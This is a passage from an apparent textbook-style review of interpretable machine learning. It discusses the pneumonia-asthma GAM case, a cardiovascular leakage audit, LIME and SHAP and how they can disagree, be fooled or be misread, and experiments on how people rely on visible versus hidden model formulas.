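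Later work narrowed this finding. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on a standard set of small photographs and split the test set in half. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points on the other, so their lead was almost entirely luck. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy varied, excluding variation due to the choice of test images. The standard deviation was 0.03 points for ordinary photographs and 0.26 for sketches. This supports the claim that seeds matter mainly on unfamiliar data, although the effect was much smaller than with pixelation. The language model BERT-large was an exception, with a standard deviation of about 2 points even on familiar data.

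Retraining with new seeds can also miss much of the ambiguity. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) reports a deliberate search for different models of a breast cancer dataset, which found three accurate networks whose most important genes didn't overlap at all with those of ten ordinary runs. Seed variation also means that researchers need more evidence before claiming that one medical imaging model beats another, according to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025).

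D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failures, in which every accurate model trained on the data tends to make the same mistake. One skin cancer network relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks did predict cancer in the training photographs, so retraining with another seed wouldn't have exposed the fault. The best-known example used to argue for interpretable models is also a structural failure.

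### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

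The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where their death rate was below average. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent such patients home, without the intensive care that had helped earlier patients survive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma variable, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was somewhat less accurate and nobody had shown that the networks had any other dangerous fault.

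*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables. It used a generalized additive model (GAM) with one term for each variable and ten for pairs of variables. On 4,352 test patients, the GAM reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison left out the neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data in the 1990s.

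The GAM also learned that asthma lowered the risk, and this time the model could be used to work through a complete repair:

1. **Fit** the model and plot its terms.
2. **Read** the plots with someone who knows the subject.
3. **Find** a pattern that breaks a requirement, here that asthma must not count as protection.
4. **Edit** the term, or add a constraint and fit the model again.
5. **Test** the result.

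In an invented case, a patient's terms other than asthma add up to −2.0 on the log-odds scale, which is a 12% risk of death. An asthma term of −0.4 lowers the risk to 8%, so a hospital that admits everyone above 10% would send this patient home. Deleting the term restores the 12% risk, and changing it to +0.4 raises the risk to 17%. Neither edit changes the other terms. Retraining without the asthma variable is less predictable, because correlated variables such as wheezing might take over part of its effect.

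The corrected model is hard to test because the test patients with asthma also received intensive care. It will probably look worse on them. A fair test would need asthma patients who received ordinary care, and hospitals can't ethically withhold treatment to create such a group. The doctors also have to choose the +0.4 themselves, because they can't estimate it from the data. Testing can still confirm that the edit hasn't made predictions worse for other patients.

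When Caruana and colleagues read the other terms, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers of the 1990s hadn't noticed either pattern. The heart rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the dataset contained no values in that range. Apparently, whoever recorded the data had entered every normal heart rate as 0.

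These discoveries are good evidence that reading a model is useful, because nobody had to suspect lung disease or heart rate beforehand. But the first two remained unconfirmed, and the people reading the model already knew about asthma and what it implied. A few cases also don't establish the much stronger position Caruana (2017) later took in a talk, that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, isn't safe until an expert can understand and edit it.

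Editing has become easier since then. Rudin and colleagues describe GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors and other experts adjust a GAM's curves on screen. They summarize the case for this approach as "understandable models have understandable flaws".

### The 2026 cardiovascular audit

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on a large American health survey. The models had to identify which of 442,067 respondents in 2022 had ever had a heart attack; 5.7% said they had. The models ranged from logistic regression and an EBM to boosted trees, a neural network and two tabular foundation models.

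Earlier studies of this survey had reported AUCs of about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suspected leakage, meaning that some variables were consequences of the heart disease the models were supposed to detect. They singled out a diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease, and a chest scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because they have already found a heart problem.

| Variables | Lowest AUC of the ten | EBM | Highest AUC of the ten |
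|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 0.8905 | 0.8927 | 0.8933 |
| 37, without angina and chest scan | 0.8395 | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |
| 36, also without prior stroke | 0.8309 | 0.8354 | 0.8362 |
| 15, simple self-reports only | 0.8178 | 0.8225 | 0.8225 |

Removing the two variables lowered the AUC of every model by about 0.05, many times the difference between the models. With 37 variables, the AUC of TabICL, a foundation model, was 0.001 higher than the EBM's, well within the 0.005 margin that the researchers had chosen in advance. TabICL took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took 0.1 seconds.

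The audit is strong evidence that an interpretable model can match black boxes on this kind of data. It is weaker evidence that reading a model exposes leakage, because the researchers assigned every variable to its group before fitting any models.

They then chose a threshold at which the EBM would detect at least 85% of past heart attacks. At that threshold, it detected 89.0% of the men's and 75.4% of the women's. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five random splits of the data, and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, had almost the same gap. The researchers tried several remedies. In the table, specificity is the share of people without a past heart attack whom the model leaves unflagged, and precision is the share of flagged people who have had one.

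| Model and remedy | Gap in detection | Specificity | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, no remedy | 0.128 | 0.679 | 0.038 |
| EBM, sex terms halved | 0.041 | 0.670 | 0.062 |
| EBM, sex terms deleted | 0.043 | 0.648 | 0.083 |
| EBM, sex terms edited and an offset for each sex | 0.010 | 0.664 | 0.070 |
| EBM, a threshold for each sex | 0.013 | 0.663 | 0.070 |
| EBM, reweighted training data | 0.009 | 0.662 | 0.069 |
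| XGBoost, no remedy | 0.127 | 0.679 | 0.038 |
| XGBoost, a threshold for each sex | 0.011 | 0.664 | 0.070 |
| XGBoost, reweighted training data | 0.012 | 0.661 | 0.069 |

The edit that nearly closed the gap adds a fixed amount c to the log-odds of everyone of one sex. This has the same effect as changing that group's threshold from t to

σ(σ⁻¹(t) − c)

where σ converts log-odds to a probability. If t is 0.5 and c is 0.5 for women, the model flags women from 0.38 upwards. It is therefore no surprise that separate thresholds worked as well, and they work just as well on a black box. Bin Tareaf and colleagues prefer the edit because it is reversible and leaves a record, but a published pair of thresholds has the same advantages and is shorter.

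All the successful remedies made something else worse. For every 100,000 people without a heart attack, about 1,500 more received a false alarm, and the gap in precision nearly doubled. Differences between age groups were much larger than those between the sexes. Using a separate threshold for each age band reduced the gap between age groups from 0.597 to 0.073, but also lowered specificity from 0.684 to 0.559.

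The researchers also checked how well the models expressed uncertainty, using conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers designed to include the right one 90% of the time. The sets met that target overall, but they included the right answer only 86% of the time for men and 82% for people aged 60 or over. The EBM, XGBoost and TabICL all had this problem. Calibrating each group separately fixed it, though the EBM then gave the unhelpful answer "either" for 71% of the older group, up from 59%.

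When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the unchanged models and thresholds to 430,755 respondents from 2023, AUC fell by less than 0.002 and the models still detected about 86% of past heart attacks. Both years come from the same survey, so this is a fairly easy test.

### Faults that a reader can miss

The asthma fault was easy to spot because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The angina variable would be harder to catch. A curve on which angina sharply raises the risk of a heart attack looks right to a cardiologist, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis may have come after the attack, or that the survey reached only people who had survived. A model trained on this survey identifies people who have already had a heart attack, rather than predicting who will have one.

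Other curves are hard to judge. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors treating patients over 85 differently might explain the second, but they can't rule out that the model fitted noise. An expert who smooths out such a jump may be removing a real effect. The curves also depend on which other variables are in the model, and equally accurate GAMs can have conflicting curves.

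Large models take a long time to read. Caruana and colleagues also built a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, so instead of reading them all, they looked at the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. This can explain those three predictions, but it could easily miss a dangerous term that applies to other patients.

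Deleting a term may not remove its influence, because proxies (variables that carry some of the same information) stay in the model. In the cardiovascular audit, a detection gap of 0.043 between the sexes remained after the researchers deleted every term involving sex but kept others, such as height and weight. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that proxies account for most of the disparity, but their figures don't clearly support that. They report the size of the gap without its direction, and halving the sex terms had already reduced it to 0.041. Deleting the terms may have overcorrected, leaving the model better at detecting heart attacks in women than in men. The gap in precision is consistent with this, since it is about 0.070 where detection is nearly equal and rises to 0.083 when the terms are gone. On either reading, a model that ignores sex doesn't detect heart attacks equally well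 in both sexes.

### Stress tests and constraints for black boxes

People can also look for unstated requirements without an interpretable model. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) did this with XGBoost and the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients. The model predicted whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each variable should affect survival, with everything else unchanged. From the answers and further discussion, they settled on nine variables, including age and tumour stage, for which an increase should only ever lower survival.

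They then drew a partial dependence plot for each variable. For tumour stage, this meant giving every test patient the same stage, averaging the predicted survival, and repeating this for each stage. Even with 68,345 training patients, some curves rose where they should have fallen. Adding the nine constraints removed these reversals and left the AUC at 0.77, so ordinary testing could not have distinguished the model that met the clinicians' requirements from the one that didn't.

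Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could tell the two models apart by looking at individual predictions. Six clinicians compared charts of the most important variables for 216 patients. They saw the difference more clearly when the models had reached their predictions in very different ways, so subtle violations may be hard to notice one patient at a time.

A contrastive test could also have exposed the asthma problem in a neural network. Someone would have had to change asthma from "no" to "yes" for each patient and see whether the predicted risk fell. Checking all 46 variables this way is no more work than reading 46 curves. But a network can combine variables freely, so a variable may have a harmless effect on average and a dangerous one in a small group. There are 1,035 pairs to check and 15,180 sets of three. The GAM contains only ten of those pairs and no sets of three,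 so a doctor who has read its 56 terms has seen the whole model.

Constraints enforce requirements that people have already thought of, but adding one can still be informative. If accuracy falls noticeably when analysts forbid asthma from lowering the predicted risk, the data link asthma to lower risk, and they should find out why. The constraint wouldn't fully repair the model, since the estimated effect of asthma would probably be zero rather than an increase in risk.

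The methods therefore suit different faults:

| Fault | Reading a GAM | Retraining with new seeds | Stress test | Asking experts for constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma seems protective | Likely to find it | No, every run learns it | Yes, if somebody varies asthma | Yes, if somebody asks about asthma |
| Survival rises with tumour stage | Likely to find it | Only if runs disagree | Yes, if somebody varies the stage | Yes |
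| Retinal networks differ on a new camera | Doesn't apply to images | Yes, with photographs from that camera | Yes, with photographs from that camera | Unlikely |
| Heart attacks in women go undetected | Shows the sex terms but not the gap | No, the gap is stable | Yes, by counting cases by sex | Unlikely |
| Angina was diagnosed after the heart attack | Unlikely, the curve looks sensible | No | Only with records that include dates | No, experts would approve the direction |

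For the angina problem, a simpler check is to ask when and why somebody recorded each variable. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did this before they trained any models, and it works equally well for an EBM and a neural network.

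## How faithful and how informative the explanations are

An explanation can help people find a model's faults only if it matches the model. But a faithful explanation needn't be true about the world, and it may or may not help the person reading it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a black box to sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but the explanation for one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word has nothing to do with religion, but the model apparently relied on it. The explanation was useful because it gave the developers a reason not to trust the 94% accuracy.

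Two of the best-known methods for explaining a black box's predictions are LIME and SHAP.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near a single case. It makes altered copies z of the case x, runs the black box f on each, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

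The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the altered copy z and the original x grows. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, for example by limiting how many words g may use. Altered copies of a text leave out some of its words.

Suppose a spam filter gives an email a 95% chance of being spam, and LIME tests the words "prize" and "free" by deleting them:

| Words left in | Black box | Weight | LIME's linear model |
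|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |
| "prize" only | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| "free" only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The best-fitting linear model gives "prize" a weight of 0.55 and "free" 0.35. It ranks the words sensibly, but deleting "prize" lowers the prediction by 0.70. The two words reinforce each other, which a plain sum can't represent. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the black box is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

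### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. With M features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum is over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. This is the same as adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the expected prediction when feature i is added.

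In the spam example, we can treat an unknown word as a deleted one. Adding "prize" first raises the prediction from 0.20 to 0.45, and adding it second raises the prediction from 0.25 to 0.95. Its credit is the average of these two increases, 0.25 and 0.70, which is 0.475. The credit for "free" is the average of 0.05 and 0.50, or 0.275. The credits add up to 0.75, the difference between 0.95 and 0.20.

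Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy. They also require that a missing feature gets no credit, and that a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They prove that, among explanations that add up credits, only Shapley values have all three properties. But the theorem holds for a given v, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of v also has consequences.

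The choice matters for tables because nobody can delete a person's age. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average prediction among cases that share the known values. To make this easier to compute, they often assume the features are independent, which in effect combines one person's age with another's criminal record. Suppose a model uses only the number of prior offences, and a second column in the table duplicates it. Under the original definition, the duplicate gets half the credit, because knowing it reveals the number of priors. Under the independence assumption, it gets none, because the model ignores it. Someone who wants to know whether a model uses race would get different answers from the two versions.

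### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary, and that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time can't be trusted because nobody knows which 10% is wrong. But a true statement about a single case, such as how much less debt would have got an applicant the loan, can be perfectly faithful without making the black box unnecessary.

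The second point is too pessimistic in one respect. If a simple model that imitates a black box agrees with it on 900 of 1,000 cases, anyone who can run both models can identify the other 100 and withhold the explanation for them. Defendants with a COMPAS score can't do this because they don't have access to the black box.

The share of matching predictions doesn't measure how often the stated reasons are right. It can overstate this because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons, as with the imitation that used race. If the data contain two identical columns of prior offences, and the black box uses one while the imitation uses the other, the models agree on every record. Only an artificial record in which the columns differ would reveal the mistake. The share can also understate how often the reasons are right. A black box may give someone a 51% risk and the imitation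 49%, which puts them on opposite sides of a 50% cutoff even though both rely on the same variables in nearly the same way.

Rudin proposes calling separate explanations of a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. This would settle part of the dispute, because "the model usually gives younger people higher scores" can be true even if it doesn't describe the model's formula. Such a summary might be enough for a developer, but not for a defendant who wants to contest a particular score. Rudin also points out that a team with a black box and a separate explanation has two models to troubleshoot. When an explanation looks strange, the team first has to work out which model is at fault.

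### Hiding a biased model

A dishonest owner can hide a model's discrimination from the methods used to explain it. LIME and SHAP explain a black box by running it on altered cases, many of which look unlike any real record. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this by building models that decided real cases purely by race or, for German loan applicants, by gender, but followed a harmless rule on cases that looked artificial.

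The table gives the share of test cases in which a harmless feature took over from the sensitive one as the most important in the explanation:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS records | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless rule used two features, and the disguise succeeded 67% and 71% of the time on the first two datasets. Disguising the models against SHAP also made them follow the original biased rule less closely. They matched it on 91% of the COMPAS cases, 80% of the German ones and 75% of the communities, while the models built to fool LIME matched it every time.

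This is strong evidence that a regulator shouldn't clear a model based on LIME or SHAP alone. It doesn't show how often the methods misdescribe a model whose owner is honest. A much simpler audit would have caught these models, because counting a model's real predictions by race reveals whether it decides purely by race. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence against the attack. Publishing the model would also prevent this trick, because readers would see the separate rule for artificial cases.

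### When methods disagree

Even honest users face the problem that different methods give different explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, the order of those features and the direction of their effects. Nearly all thought the raw values weren't comparable between methods.

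Krishna and colleagues defined measures of how much two explanation methods agree. If one method ranks priors, age and sex as the top three features and another ranks priors, charge and age, they share two of the three, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Only priors has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 1/3.

The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs:

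- On the COMPAS records, the rankings from ten of the 15 pairs of methods were negatively correlated for some defendants. Agreement on the top five features was higher, but there were only seven features, so two random lists of five would share 71% on average.
- On news text, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
- On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two methods that score individual pixels, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001.

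Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to a score for each year of age, and a defendant is exactly of average age. A method that measures slopes reports 0.05. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies the weight by the distance from the average, so it reports zero. The first result reflects that the model uses age, and the second that this defendant's age doesn't set him apart from the average person.

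When explanation methods disagree, users who don't know what each method measures can't resolve the conflict. In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses indicated that practitioners either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to train models that lets developers control how much the methods disagree. Users then see fewer conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

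### Why a positive credit doesn't mean "more is better"

People often use SHAP to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits it gives to features add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature's credit depends only on that feature's curve.

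The problem appears even with a single feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, compared with an average of 40%. Any complete method must give income a credit of +20 percentage points. But the credit is the same whether the model's curve is rising or falling at her income, so she can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

The theorem generalises this example. For any behaviour near the case and any credit, a sufficiently flexible class contains a model that has both, because the model can do whatever is needed elsewhere to produce the right average. Suppose someone uses the credit to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the same for the other. Then

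sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip reaches 1 without looking at the model.

This is a worst-case result, since the rule has to work for every model in the class. The methods might work better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the credit at x = 1 and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of cases, under a mild condition on the baseline. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the prediction. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

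SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but some researchers mistake its comparison with the average for a forecast of what changing a feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results. Changing the feature and running the model again is more reliable, and it works for any black box that people can query. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and a GAM without pairwise terms makes the extra runs unnecessary, because the applicant can see whether the income curve rises or falls.

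### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

In September 2026, Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much of a model its explanations convey. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reconstruct the predictions from it. The test has four steps:

1. Train a black box and explain it using the training data.
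2. Turn the explanation into one curve per feature. For SHAP and LIME, this means averaging the credits of cases with similar values of the feature.
3. Add up the curves and a constant, without fitting any weights.
4. Compare the result with the black box on new cases.

The test covered 13 real datasets and four kinds of black box. Besides SHAP and LIME, it included partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects (ALE). ALE produces a similar kind of curve to partial dependence plots but relies on smaller and more realistic changes to each feature. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the rebuilt model reproduces. AUC measures how well each model predicts the actual outcomes and applies only to the classification tasks.

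| Model | R² against the black box | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | – | 0.917 |
| GAM trained on the outcomes | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

The model rebuilt from SHAP has an R² within 0.022 of the black box's and 0.005 of the GAM's. The model rebuilt from LIME does worse than an ordinary linear model, partly because LIME's curves are too flat. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves, its R² rose to 0.762. Shuffling the values along each curve made every R² negative, which confirms that the scores depend on the content of the explanations.

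Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results are some evidence against Rudin's position, since a team can keep the black box's higher accuracy and still get an explanation that conveys nearly as much about the task as a GAM would. They add that the results don't settle other questions, such as whether people can contest a decision.

The AUC figures are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look, because they measure how well the rebuilt models predict real outcomes, and a model can do that well for different reasons than the black box. The R² of 0.798 measures agreement with the black box's predictions directly, and it leaves about a fifth of the variation in those predictions unexplained.

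A sum of one-variable curves can't show interactions, to which Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the additive models and the black box. For instance, if a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero, both partial dependence curves are flat. A hospital that chose the black box for its extra 0.017 of AUC would therefore get an explanation that omits the likely source of the improvement. If it chose the GAM, it would give up the 0.017 but see everything the model does. An EBM with pairwise terms might have narrowed the gap, but the study didn't include one.

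The sum of a model's partial dependence curves is also a less accurate summary of the model when features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer prove that this sum is the best possible additive summary when features are independent. From simulations, they estimate that ordinary levels of correlation lower R² by 1% to 2%. On their real data, however, rescaling the curves raised the average R² from 0.702 to 0.805, which suggests that the typical loss is larger.

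They also warn against predicting a new case by averaging the SHAP totals of similar cases. Each total equals the model's prediction minus its average prediction, however SHAP divides the credit among the features, so this method would work just as well with made-up credits that had the right totals. A chart whose bars add up correctly is therefore no evidence that the individual bars are right.

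Some standard measures of explanation quality also performed poorly. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked how often each of six measures gave the intact version a better score. Their own measure did so 97% of the time, and faithfulness correlation, an established measure, 98%. Complexity and sparseness did so only about a third of the time. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate credit on a few features, and random noise can have that effect.

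### Two exact formulas with opposite readings

Interpretable models avoid these problems of approximation, but people can still draw false conclusions from an exact formula. Suppose a table has two columns, a and b, that are always equal. Then the formulas

2a and 5a − 3b

give the same prediction for every row. If both columns contain 4, the first gives 8 and the second gives 20 − 12 = 8. In the first formula b doesn't matter, while in the second, a higher b lowers the score. Each is a perfectly faithful account of its own model, and no amount of data in which a equals b can favour one over the other. The choice comes from the fitting program. One that penalises the squares of the weights, for example, would prefer a + b.

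The two formulas give different predictions when the columns differ. If a new case has a = 4 and b = 6, the first formula still gives 8, but the second gives 2. Columns in real data are rarely identical, but strongly correlated ones cause a milder version of the same problem.

One remedy is to credit groups of features. In both formulas, raising a and b together by one raises the score by two, so their joint effect is clear even though their separate effects aren't. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that crediting single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and argues for crediting groups instead.

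Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found similar contradictions in real data. They trained GAMs on the COMPAS records with several algorithms. Three of the models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a range much smaller than the variation between test splits. One showed almost no effect of race, while another, built from smooth curves, showed a strong one. In the smooth model, risk also rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in jail, but the third model showed no such effect. A reader who saw only one of these models could become confident in a poorly supported view of racial bias in the data.

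The GAM with almost no race effect came from an algorithm that favours a few strong variables. This makes the explanation shorter and easier to read, but Chang and colleagues warn that such a model can absorb a racial pattern into correlated variables, where nobody notices it. Compared with a standard EBM, its loss was 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 31 of them. On a larger set of income records, the loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people.

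The algorithm also affects the shape of the curves. In intensive care records, the EBM's curve for blood oxygen had a sharp dip in risk at 332. Doctors usually didn't measure blood oxygen in healthier patients, and the missing values were filled in with the average, 332. The smooth GAM blurred the dip and underestimated the risk for other patients with similar values. But when Chang and colleagues simulated outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based GAMs still showed abrupt jumps. A jump can therefore come from the data or from the algorithm, which is another reason for caution about the jumps at ages 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model.

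Fitting several kinds of GAM is an easy precaution. A pattern that appears in all of them is more likely to be in the data, although they could all be wrong in the same way.

### Redundant conditions in trees

A decision tree can mislead even when its variables are unrelated. Suppose a tree should admit patients who have low oxygen, and also those over 65 with a fever. It happens to test age first:

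- **Over 65:** admit if oxygen is low. Otherwise, admit if there is a fever.
- **65 or under:** admit if oxygen is low.

A decision tree's path for a 70-year-old with low oxygen is "over 65, oxygen low, admit". That is exactly what the tree computed, but the patient's age made no difference, because the tree also admits everyone aged 65 or under with low oxygen. A reader could easily assume that a younger patient would have been sent home.

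In this small tree, a reader can correct the mistake by looking at the other branch. In a tree with ten levels, a path may contain several conditions that don't affect the result, and finding them means checking many other branches. A program can do this and print only the conditions that matter, which would give a fully correct post-hoc explanation of an interpretable model. A tree that tested oxygen first would also avoid the problem for this patient.

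### Coefficients are not causes

The most common way to misread a coefficient is probably to treat it as the effect of changing something in the world. Lipton notes that models trained to predict learn associations, which may come from an unobserved cause of both the input and the outcome. An association can suggest a hypothesis, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, but scientists then have to test it by other means.

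His discussion of credit scores shows that an accurate description of a model can be misleading about the world. FICO fits its credit scores with logistic regression, partly because people can interpret it, and one of the inputs is a person's debt ratio. Borrowers can improve this ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. "A lower debt ratio will raise your score" is therefore faithful to the model and useful to the borrower. But a higher limit doesn't make anyone better able to repay, so a lender who treated the coefficient as a causal effect would wrongly expect defaults to fall. If enough borrowers followed the advice, the debt ratio would also become a worse predictor.

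## How people rely on transparent and opaque models

People may make bad decisions because they misread a formula, but they can also understand a model well and still follow it when it is wrong. It helps to distinguish trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards a model. Trustworthiness is how likely the model is to do what the person needs. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

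Suppose two doctors each accept 90 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations from a model that is right 90 times. One rejects the ten wrong recommendations and makes no mistakes, while the other rejects ten correct ones and makes 20 mistakes. They rely on the model equally often and might report the same level of trust in it.

People can rely on a system too much or too little. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) gives an example of each. The pilots of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed, and the plane crashed. The captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia left the computer's route and hit a reef.

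One of Rudin and colleagues' principles is that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". People may well decide to distrust such a model, but Rudin and colleagues expect the decision to be better informed. They cite the view that interpretable AI enhances human decision-making while a black box replaces it, and in later lecture slides they write that black boxes turn computer-aided decisions into automated ones. If that is right, people who can see a model's formula should be better at overriding its mistakes than people who see only its output.

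### Pricing apartments with a visible or hidden formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on how people rely on transparent and opaque models, with 3,800 lay participants in total. The participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression.

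The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups used a model with either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either the model's coefficients or only the price it predicted. The fifth group had no model. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers built them to predict the same price for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour should come from the display. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. People with the two-variable model therefore had six facts that the model lacked, while people with the eight-variable model could add only their common sense.

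After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve new ones. For each, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate. The table shows average results for the ten ordinary apartments of the twelve.

| Display | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance between own price and model's | Error in own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, 2 variables | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
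| Visible, 8 variables | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Hidden, 2 variables | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Hidden, 8 variables | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the small formula were much better at predicting the model's output than the other groups, by about 0.9 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test statistic). But they did not follow the model significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-variable model did, although following it would have helped. All four groups did better than people without a model and worse than the model alone.

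The last two apartments had unusual layouts. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet. People who could see the formula priced this apartment at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.30 million for people who couldn't. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the mistake, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

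The other unusual apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Here too, people who saw the model's formula made larger errors than people who used a model without seeing its formula, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

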